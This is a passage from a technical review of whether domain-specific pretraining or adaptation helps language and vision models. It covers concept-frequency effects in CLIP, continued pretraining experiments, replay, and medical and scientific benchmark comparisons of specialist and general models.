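These curves can't predict where later models will level off. No network came close to zero pretraining error, so c is an extrapolation. Each curve also applies to only one set of pretraining labels, and a model trained without labels, such as DINOv2, has no comparable pretraining accuracy to plot. Models trained with a new objective could follow a different curve with a much lower limit.

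### Rare concepts in web data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often it appears in the pretraining data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted them in five collections of captioned images. An example counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the results of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

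For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds 10. If "bird" appears in a million examples and is recognized with 80% accuracy, a species of warbler with a thousand examples is recognized with 50% accuracy. Making the whole collection ten times larger raises both by 10 points and leaves the gap at 30. To bring the warbler up to 80% this way, a collection of 400 million examples would have to grow to 400 billion. By the same formula, adding 999,000 warbler pictures would be enough and would enlarge the collection by a quarter of one per cent.

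The line can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Accuracy on common concepts must level off first, and then rare ones can catch up. But more than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in each collection, so combining several web crawls would not help much.

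To test the rarest concepts directly, the researchers gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of them, including the tropical kingbird and the wormsnake. The 40 versions of CLIP they tested scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Scale helped, though. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

Udandarao and colleagues cite concurrent work by Parashar and colleagues, who used a collection of 2 billion images and also found that CLIP performs worse on rare concepts. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP-based models that had been fine-tuned on several source domains, using a domain left out of the fine-tuning.

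A test image's similarity to its closest match in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Its closeness to the name of its correct class in CLIP's embedding space, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost perfect for the images closest to their class names and nearly zero for the furthest. On the closest images, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data must contain similar images and the model must also have learned them well. Fine-tuning on their source data did little to teach the model what it had missed in pretraining, though labelled target images might do more.

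### Correlation and cause

The link between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that adding pictures of a warbler would help as much as the formula predicts. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons, such as having more lookalikes or less accurate captions.

Udandarao and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million of 200 million training examples that were most similar to the test images, so near-copies were not the cause. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts. Neither test changed the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Gu and colleagues came closer with their invented biographies, and found a sudden jump in accuracy at a threshold instead of a steady rise.

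Correlations across models have a similar weakness, because most of the networks in Abnar and colleagues' collection came from researchers who had other aims and changed several things at once. The separate tests of model size, data and training time are better evidence that scale itself caused the improvement.

Even a perfect correlation between pretraining and target accuracy would not show how much adaptation could add. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CDAN added 6 points to ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy on Office-Home but only 1 point on the camera-trap images, although the model's accuracy on the two had been similar before adaptation.

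## Controlled experiments with language models

A researcher can continue pretraining one language model on domain text and compare the result with the original. This is a more direct test than comparing many finished models.

### Continued pretraining on four domains

Gururangan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. They started from RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT that had trained on 160 gigabytes of English text, including news, books and web pages. They continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, Amazon reviews and news, with about one pass through two to eight billion tokens each time. The table gives the model's loss when it filled in hidden words in new documents from the same domain:

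| Domain | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The loss fell most for the two kinds of scientific paper, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original training text. That text already included a lot of news, and training on more news made RoBERTa slightly worse at predicting it.

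Gururangan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on eight classification tasks, two from each domain. The scores are F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 would be perfect. "Task text" means the task's own training examples with the labels removed:

| Task | Fine-tuning only | Domain text first | Task text first | Domain text, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
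| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purposes of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Extreme partisanship in news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Topics of news stories | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

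Training on domain text raised the score for citations by 12.4 points but did not change the score for news topics. The partisanship scores are too noisy to interpret because the test set has only 65 articles.

Some of the benefit may come from extra training of any kind. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues also continued pretraining on text unrelated to the task. This usually made the model worse than the original, but training on news raised the score on the citation task from 63.0 to 66.4, about a quarter of the gain from training on computer science papers.

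### Narrower slices of a domain

Task text, a narrow slice of a domain, helped on every task when it was the only addition. When it came after domain text, it added at most half a point on the four scientific tasks, but 0.7 points on classifying news by topic and 2.2 on predicting the helpfulness of reviews. So training on the task's own stories made RoBERTa better at classifying news, even though training on more general news had not.

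Continued pretraining on one part of a domain can also hurt performance on another. Training on the medical abstracts lowered the score for chemicals and proteins to 80.4, below the score with no continued pretraining. But when the text matched the task, a small amount helped more than a much larger corpus. In a version of the medical-abstract task with only 500 labelled examples, 27 megabytes of unlabelled text from the same source raised the score from 79.3 to 83.4, while the full 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised it only to 82.5.

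In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in plain text prediction. They divided Wikipedia and a collection of academic papers into 22 broad domains and 145 finer ones, and adapted a 112-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to them. They measured *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. On Wikipedia, perplexity averaged 26.5 before adaptation. Training on a broad domain such as technology lowered it to 20.7, and training on a finer one such as computing lowered it to 19.8, even though the finer domains had less text. Training on the broad domain and then the finer one lowered it to 18.8.

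More than half of the drop from 26.5 to 20.7 probably came from adapting to Wikipedia's style and format rather than to the subject, since models adapted to one broad Wikipedia domain averaged 23.3 on the others. Reid and colleagues assumed that GPT-2's training data probably included Wikipedia, but OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from it.

### When more domain text makes a model worse

Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, used the same collection and reached a less favourable result. They adapted five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B, and reported the domains where perplexity changed most. Training on a scientific domain always improved predictions in that domain, but training on a Wikipedia domain tended to make them worse, more so when the domain resembled the model's original training text.

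Reid and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out text was best, while Öncel and colleagues always made one full pass. Most of the increase in perplexity came from a few uninformative tokens such as line breaks, so it doesn't show that the models had lost knowledge of the subject. But along with RoBERTa's result on news, the increase suggests that further training on a domain the model already handles well may bring no benefit and needs careful monitoring.

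The added text also has to match the target task. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) continued BERT's pretraining on seven small text collections and tested its features on nine tasks. The gain on a task correlated strongly with how many of its words and phrases appeared in the added text, and poorly matched text sometimes made the features worse.

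### Domain text from the start

In these experiments, domain text came after general pretraining. In March 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation published a test of mixing domain text into pretraining from the beginning. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of pretraining data matters, but the experiment controls for the most obvious alternative explanations.

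The researchers pretrained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. One version used only general text. In the others, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens came from a single domain, which was music (mostly tunes written in letters), mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each domain set had only about 300 million tokens, so a model with a 5% share went through its set about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same domain set, tried several learning rates, and kept the version that did best on held-out domain text. All the models therefore had access to the same domain data, but those given it in pretraining saw it earlier and more often.

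| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The middle column shows how much sooner a model given domain text early in training matched the general model's best result. The last column compares the model given early domain text with a general model three times its size that was also fine-tuned on the domain.

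The 133% figure for proofs is less impressive than it sounds because the larger model's advantage was small. Early domain text reduced the loss by 1.5%, a third more than that advantage, so tripling the model's size must have reduced the loss by only about 1.1%. For chemistry, the same calculation puts the larger model's advantage at about 3.5%, and early domain text closed less than a quarter of that gap.

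These small reductions in loss came with better answers. After 200 billion tokens of pretraining, early domain text raised accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics questions and up to 4 points on music theory.

### Overfitting and forgetting

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Fine-tuning used only domain text, and the models began to overfit after about five passes through it. During pretraining, they could make many more passes through the domain text without overfitting, because general text made up most of every batch. A model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. The company's researchers think this is because the already trained model started fine-tuning with a lower domain loss and could stop sooner.

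Less fine-tuning also means less *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Gururangan and colleagues found that continued pretraining raised RoBERTa's loss on text like its original training data from 1.19 to 1.63 when the new text was biomedical papers, and to 2.07 when it was Amazon reviews. In the company's experiment, mixing up to 5% domain text into pretraining hardly affected general performance, and the models trained on the mix then lost less of that performance during fine-tuning.

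Repetition eventually does harm during pretraining too. The researchers modelled the loss on held-out domain text after T tokens of pretraining as

L(T) = A·T⁻ᵃ + C + G·Tᵍ

where a and g are positive. The first two terms are the loss on the domain text used for training, which falls toward a floor of C. The last term is the extra loss on new text, which grows as the model repeats the same examples. A larger share of domain text speeds up both learning and overfitting, so the best share depends on the length of pretraining. With under 30 billion tokens, a 10% share of music worked best. By about 280 billion, 2% had overtaken 5%.

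Early mixing can fail when the domain set is small. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing helped in short pretraining runs, but its advantage shrank in long ones and sometimes became a disadvantage. Even at a 0.1% share, pretraining on 200 billion tokens repeats a 3-million-token set about 67 times. For the 30-million-token set, saving the music for the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With that schedule and a 1% share, the model still overfitted the 3-million-token set.

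### Does coverage remove the benefit?

The same researchers tested this more directly with English-to-Japanese translation. They pretrained models with 160 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly English web text, and varied the share of Japanese web text from zero to 10%. For some models, the pretraining data also included matching English and Japanese sentence pairs. They then fine-tuned all the models on those pairs.

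Seeing the pairs early reduced the final loss by about 5% when Japanese made up 0.1% of the web text, but by only about 2% when it made up 10%. Lowering the share below 0.1% made little further difference.

This is good evidence that broader coverage reduces the value of early domain data. But removing about three-fifths of the benefit took a hundredfold increase in Japanese text, and only one more tenfold increase is possible, since the web text would then be entirely Japanese.

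Japanese web text also covers translation only partially. It teaches a model Japanese, but not which Japanese sentence corresponds to a given English one. The researchers chose the early sentence pairs for the target and gave them up to 5% of the pretraining tokens, so they were adapting the model at an earlier stage. A supporter of broad pretraining could still fairly reply that these pairs were a form of coverage, and that real web data contain some translations.

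It is hard to tell in advance whether pretraining already covers a domain. In the Japanese experiment, five standard measures of text similarity all predicted the gains well. When the researchers applied them to music, proofs and chemistry, the domain closest to web text depended on the measure. One measure ranked music closest, even though music had gained the most from early exposure.

### What longer pretraining does to fine-tuning

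The Japanese experiment compares earlier and later use of domain data, so it doesn't show how much worse a model would be without any. For that, the relevant quantity is the difference in domain loss before and after fine-tuning. The researchers found that this gain varied smoothly with the length of pretraining and fitted it with

gain = a·Tᵇ + c

with new constants for each domain and share of domain text. If b is negative and a is positive, longer pretraining reduces the gain toward c, and fine-tuning becomes unnecessary only if c is zero.

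This curve can't show whether the gain from fine-tuning eventually disappears. The researchers always kept the best version of the model, so fine-tuning could not appear harmful. They also fitted the curve to runs of a few hundred billion tokens. Many open models have trained on trillions, so the curve is a weak guide to how much fine-tuning would improve them.

The short runs also weaken the company's cost calculation. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with domain text costs far more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. The researchers estimate that the savings cover the extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. A hospital that processed ten million tokens a day would need about 270 years to reach that total, though a large online service could reach it quickly.

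The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. A rough count, with six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token processed in use, gives about 300 billion tokens instead of a trillion. More importantly, the 3-billion-parameter model in the comparison was trained on only 200 billion tokens. In practice, a developer could fine-tune an open model trained on many times more, and the experiment doesn't show that a small model given domain text early in training would match it.

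### Better fine-tuning as an alternative

Another way to reduce overfitting is to mix general text into fine-tuning, a technique called *replay*. When the company's researchers tried this with music, mixing in 10% general text helped the general model, but it still did much worse than a model trained on music early and fine-tuned without replay.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) independently tested replay on models with 150 million parameters, using only 4 million tokens of target data. They expressed gains as data efficiency, where a factor of 2 means the comparison method would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. Under ordinary fine-tuning, replay improved data efficiency by a factor of up to 1.87.

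They also tried treating pretraining and fine-tuning as one continuous run, with target data at the end and a single learning-rate schedule. In the table, the first column compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two show further gains on top of it:

| Target | One continuous run | Adding replay | Adding replay and early target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 9.92 times | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |
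| Mathematics | 6.37 times | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| Following instructions | 2.77 times | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |

For code and mathematics, the change in training schedule mattered much more than seeing the data early. Early data added nothing for code, even though code was the target least like the general text, which had been filtered to remove code. This doesn't fit the company's finding that early exposure helps most in unfamiliar domains. The experiments differ greatly in scale, though, and the company's results show that very small domain datasets can behave differently.

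Replay also helped at a larger scale. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on web navigation and on Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on navigation and up to 2 points on Basque questions. These results suggest that some of the apparent need for early domain data comes from poor fine-tuning, and that a developer who can't change pretraining may recover part of the benefit.

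### Text that is present but not learned

Average loss can improve even when a model fails to learn particular facts in the domain, which can happen when those facts make up too little of the training text. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a small model learned almost none of a set of invented biographies until their share of the training text passed a threshold. Real sources often have tiny shares. For example, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model.

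Longer training compensates poorly for a small share of biographies in the training data. When the share was high, halving it roughly doubled the training a 70-million-parameter model needed. Below about 40%, the requirement grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

The threshold also applied to a simple skill, finding the slope between two points. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of the calculation, and mixed the collection with general web text. Models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as their size or the collection's share of the mixture increased.

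Gu and colleagues also tested real facts by continuing the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. When the biographies made up 10% of the training data, the model learned slowly. At 20%, it forgot so much general text that they stopped the run early. As with the invented biographies, discarding some of the text helped, and dropping half the biographies while keeping their share at 10% quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding very short summaries of name, birth date and occupation increased the number about twentyfold, again without raising the share.

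The form of domain text can matter as much as its quantity. Gu and colleagues caution that sudden jumps may be harder to see in ordinary mixed data, where facts vary in difficulty and cross the threshold at different points.

### Larger models

Most of these models are very small by 2026 standards, and the evidence is mixed on whether larger models need less adaptation. Öncel and colleagues found that continued pretraining changed larger models less. But in the company's experiment, the benefit of early music data grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. Its researchers suggest that larger models memorise a small domain dataset more easily during fine-tuning, and so benefit more from anything that limits overfitting.

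Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, tested this with versions of Qwen2.5 that had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They expected specialisation to help larger models less, because these have room for both general and specialist knowledge. They collected 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and used automatic filters to pick out 8.4 billion tokens each on law, medicine and accounting. They trained one copy of each model on the whole collection for a single pass. With the same amount of computation, they trained each of the other copies on one filtered subset for seven passes.

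The general copies were trained on the whole collection, which included every page in the legal subset, so they had the same coverage of law. The specialised copies still gave higher probability to the correct answers on Brazilian professional exams at every model size. The 14-billion-parameter legal model did better than its general counterpart with 4.3 times less computation. This reduction grew with model size, although the researchers had expected it to shrink.

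The experiment's use of Portuguese favours specialisation. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose the language because open training data contain relatively little of it, and they expected this to make the effect larger. The result also shows the benefit of concentrating a fixed training budget on one subject. With a much larger budget, the general copy could have made seven passes through the legal pages too.

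In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters during training on German medical text. An AI judge's preference for the models' answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the early gains were mostly in style, so a partly adapted model may sound like a doctor before its medical knowledge improves much.

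Larger adapted models came closer to matching the next size up, but each point of improvement in the judge's ratings took roughly ten times as much computation as it did for the smallest models. Doll and colleagues saw no severe forgetting after they merged each adapted model's weights with the original's.

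## General and specialist models compared head to head

Most of the models in those controlled experiments were small, and researchers trained them only to study how training works. A hospital or laboratory has to choose among finished models. Whether a specialist model looks worth having depends on which model it is compared with. That may be the general model its developers started from, the strongest general model on the market, or a model trained only on the target data.

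### Medical models against their own starting points

The largest recent comparison, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), tested 61 language models on 30 medical benchmarks. It ran some models in several settings, for a total of 71 entries. A program can check the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, which include exam questions and clinical calculations. The other 11 require open-ended answers, such as a treatment plan, which other language models grade.

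They summarise the results as a *win rate*. On each benchmark, an entry gets one point for every other entry it beats and half a point for every tie, and dividing by the number of other entries gives a figure between 0 and 1. The overall win rate of a model m is a weighted average over benchmarks:

WR(m) = Σ_d log(N_d) · WR_d(m) / Σ_d log(N_d)

Here WR_d(m) is the model's win rate on benchmark d, and N_d is the number of questions in it. A benchmark with 10,000 questions counts twice as much as one with 100. A win rate measures how a model compares with the others, so a rise of 0.04 doesn't mean the model answered 4% more questions correctly.

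For five medical models, the results also include the general model that the developers started from. The table gives win rates on the 19 checkable benchmarks and the hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, that each model needed to answer them:

| General model | Medical version | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical | Chip-hours, general | Chip-hours, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
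| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | 6 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 6 | 47 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | 17 | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | 403 | 241 |

(A smaller table in the paper puts AntAngelMed and its starting point almost level, at 0.489 and 0.487, but the text and the full ranking agree on the figures above.)

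Four of the five medical versions did better than the models they were adapted from. Medical training moved Gemma 3 27B from 51st to 36th out of 71. Warner and colleagues take this as evidence that adapting a model to medicine is useful, and they expect further gains from adapting the best general models.

Part of the gain may instead come from models writing out their reasoning before they answer, as many recent models do. This usually improves their scores. Warner and colleagues point out that Baichuan-M2 does this and Qwen2.5 32B doesn't. The four medical models that improved needed about four to nine times as many chip-hours as their starting points to answer the same questions. Some of that increase may come from server settings, which the team did not optimise for every model, but most of it probably comes from longer answers.

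Without any medical training, longer reasoning can produce gains about as large as those in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for how much they reason. Turning it from low to high raised the 20-billion-parameter version's score from 0.482 to 0.536 and the 120-billion-parameter version's from 0.552 to 0.587. The pairs therefore can't show how much the medical content of the training contributed.

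Baichuan-M3 is a better test of the medical content because it used less computing than Qwen3 235B. It matched Qwen3 on the checkable benchmarks and was clearly ahead on the open-ended ones, scoring 0.568 against 0.516. But specialisation seems to have made it worse at using tools. When Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code interpreter for medical calculations, Baichuan-M3 got 77 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, and in 96% of them it never called a tool. They think it lost the ability to do so during its medical training.

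### German medical text

A study of German medical text used continued pretraining, which makes it easier to say what the adaptation consisted of. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 5.1 billion words of medical text from a German web collection and trained three models on it for two passes. They then merged each model's weights with those of the original, because continued pretraining had weakened its ability to follow instructions. These are average scores on four German medical tests:

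| Model | Original | Adapted and merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The text came from the open web, the same kind of source general models train on, but it still raised both small models' average scores by more than 6 points. The 24-billion-parameter model gained half as much, and part of that gain could be chance, because each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

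The difference was sharper when an AI judge compared open-ended answers. The judge preferred the adapted Qwen model to the original in 66% of cases. Adaptation also raised Qwen's win rate against the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model from 9% to 31%. But the adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original version. Doll and colleagues suspect that their merging method, which they had not tuned for larger models, may be partly responsible.

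In both medical comparisons, adaptation tended to add less when the starting model was stronger. Malaquias Junior and colleagues expected the same pattern in their Portuguese experiments but found the opposite. However, they gave the general and specialised copies the same amount of extra training, while the medical studies compared an adapted model with one that got no extra training. A stronger model also makes fewer errors to begin with, so its gain would be somewhat smaller even if adaptation always removed the same fraction of errors.

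After adaptation, the Qwen and Mistral 7B models made fewer unsupported statements and contradicted themselves less often, but they became wordier. The judge also found that Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation.

### A medical model that finds jargon everywhere

Medical training can also make a small model worse at something that looks squarely medical. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models read a line from a patient's record and picked the right definition of a term from five options. In the other, they decided whether a term in the record was jargon, meaning that a layperson would probably not understand it:

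| Task | General model | Medical model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Spotting jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The difference in definitions is within the margin of error, so medical training had no clear effect there. The difference in spotting jargon is too large to be chance. Only the medical model was wrong on 368 terms, 367 of which were ordinary terms it had called jargon. It was also more often wrong when it was confident.

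Keng and Sun traced the error to parts of the network that both versions share. They treated each answer as a sum of contributions from the network's parts and learned a new weight for each part from 1,200 examples. The new weights almost switched off two parts that pushed the medical model toward answering "jargon", and its accuracy rose to 56.1%. They conclude that medical training mostly strengthened existing parts of the network and did not rebuild its knowledge, though their method measures only each part's direct effect on the answer.

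The way the terms were labeled weakens this result. Medical experts had marked all of them as hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then moved a term to the "not jargon" group if its medical definition was close to an everyday dictionary meaning. So when the medical model classified "tablet" or "addiction" as jargon, this counted as an error even though it matched the experts' original marking. The study also compares only two models, which differ in training procedure as well as in medical content.

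UltraMedical's developers did not train it to judge what patients understand, and knowing more medicine doesn't necessarily help with that. A hospital that wants simpler letters for patients should test models for that skill directly.

### Specialists against the strongest general models

A medical model can outperform the model it was adapted from and still do worse than an unadapted general model. An early example came from finance. In March 2023, the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was about half financial. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model of undisclosed size, the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better at answering questions about company reports, while BloombergGPT was slightly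 better at identifying names in financial text.

General models also lead the medical ranking. On the checkable benchmarks, models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the first five places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, was eighth. On the open-ended benchmarks, where Warner and colleagues tested only 12 models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second with 0.639 and 0.624. Baichuan-M3 was third with 0.568, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). An OpenAI model was among the judges on every open-ended benchmark, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models.

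These results don't contradict the gains from medical training. If S is the specialist's score, B the score of the general model it started from and G the score of the strongest general model, then

S − G = (S − B) + (B − G)

The first bracket is the gain from adaptation. The second is the gap between two general models, and adaptation has nothing to do with it. For MedGemma 27B and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the sum is

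0.502 − 0.663 = (0.502 − 0.461) + (0.461 − 0.663)

or −0.161 = 0.041 − 0.202. Medical training helped, but the developers started from a model that was much further behind than medical training could make up.

The gap between general models reflects differences in size, age and training methods. Qwen3 8B, a general model with less than a third of MedGemma 27B's parameters, tied with it at 0.502. Baichuan-M2 beat Qwen2.5 32B by 0.052, but Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. A specialist takes time to build, and while its developers work on it, other companies release better general models. Even then, the specialist may keep some advantage, as Baichuan-M2 did on the open-ended benchmarks, where it scored 0.476 to Qwen3 30B's 0.413.

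### Laboratory evidence

The gap was wider on a test of scientific images. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each requires a model to interpret evidence such as a spectrum, a gel or a microscope image and draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four specialist science models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, scored highest, at 54.9%.

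All four specialists belong to one family, Intern, because few other science models can read images. Their individual scores show why the average is a poor guide:

| Science model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% |
| Intern-S2 Preview, 35 billion parameters | 22.0% |
| Intern-S2 Preview, 397 billion parameters | 29.0% |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion parameters | 32.8% |

Size mattered, since the larger preview model beat the smaller one by 7 points. But Intern-S1 Pro, the oldest of the four, came last despite having about a trillion parameters. The final Intern-S2 scored almost 4 points more than its preview version of the same size. It also beat eight of the 24 general models, although one of the eight, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer 500 of the questions, and the team counted every refusal as an error.

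Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or settings. They did not compare the Intern models with the general models they started from, so nobody can divide the 12-point difference between the equation's two bracketed terms. Science training could have raised the scores of all four models and still produced the same averages.

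About 40% of the mistakes made by three of the Intern models came from relying on familiar knowledge over what the image showed. The median across all 28 models was 21.5%, and no general model exceeded 29%. These percentages are approximate because AI labellers assigned the causes, which experts then reviewed. They suggest that science training can teach a model the usual answer so well that it misses an unusual result. But this kind of mistake accounted for only 24% of the larger Intern-S2 Preview's errors, so science training doesn't always have this effect.

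General models can use specialised software. ChemCrow and Coscientist, two systems that Han and colleagues mention, let a general language model use chemistry tools or laboratory equipment. Han and colleagues tested more ordinary tools on their own questions, giving eleven models web search and ten of them a code interpreter as well. All eleven scored higher, but the best accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. None of the models had specialised scientific tools, so the test doesn't show how much those would add.

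A user who can send data to any company can choose the highest-scoring model, which in these tests was usually a general one. A hospital that must keep records on its own computers may be limited to smaller open models, so the gain from adaptation matters more. Doll and colleagues had this situation in mind. Their adapted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model closed about half of the gap to the 24-billion-parameter model on medical tests, but a hospital with hardware for the larger model would still have done better with that one, even unadapted.

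### Pretrained models against training from scratch

None of these comparisons includes a model trained without pretraining, so they can't show whether pretraining was worthwhile. Xu and colleagues tested this in three fields that have large pretrained models: genomics, satellite images and time series such as electricity use.

For genomics and satellite images, the researchers started from standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a DNA sequence or across an image. An automatic search chose the filter's width and the spacing between the points it reads for each layer, and another search chose the training settings. The whole process used only data from the target task and never took substantially more computing than fine-tuning a pretrained model.

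For time series, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous k values:

x̂_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + … + a_k x_{t−k}

Common software for choosing k automatically stops at about five. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 past values, so their largest model had only 513 adjustable numbers. The table compares the averages in each field:

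| Field | Best pretrained model | Directly trained, tuned | Directly trained, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.694 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks (higher is better) | 78.8 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Time series, 28 tasks (error, lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.556 |

In genomics, the tuned networks beat every pretrained model on average, including some with 2.5 billion parameters, mostly because they did well on tasks about chemical changes to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. On satellite images, they scored within a point of the best pretrained model. In time series, four pretrained models had a lower average error, but the best of them led by only about 2%. The older automatic method, which has a short memory, had an error of 0.896, so a developer who compared a new pretrained model only with that method would have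 greatly overestimated the model's advantage.

The directly trained models still performed well when Xu and colleagues gave every model only a fifth of the target data. One pretrained model beat them on satellite images, one on time series and two on genomics.

These results are evidence against pretraining on data from a single field, which is how almost all the genomics and satellite models were trained. Those models are specialists, so their failure to do better is little evidence about models trained on broad data. The one general image model in the satellite test was Swin, pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, it scored 76.7, lower than the tuned, directly trained networks and most of the satellite models. But Swin is small by current standards, and the study predates DINOv3, whose web-trained version did as well on satellite benchmarks as the version trained on satellite images.

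The results also don't show that pretraining is useless in these fields. Scientists use genomics models to explore DNA as well as to predict labels, and the benchmarks don't measure how useful they are for exploration.

### When the pretraining task resembles the target task

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, also tested single-field pretraining, using two models pretrained on prostate scans from several thousand patients each. One of them, ProFound, learned by filling in hidden parts of a scan, and it did well on tasks that also involve restoring an image. It scored 21% higher than a purpose-built network at correcting distortions and 16% higher at sharpening low-resolution scans.

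Pretraining barely improved ProFound's ability to grade how suspicious a scan looked for cancer. The fine-tuned model scored 0.634, and the same network trained from scratch scored 0.620. With only 148 patients in the test set, that difference could easily be chance. The pretraining data all showed prostates, so it covered the domain well, but the pretraining task did not require the network to learn the features that a radiologist uses to judge a lesion.

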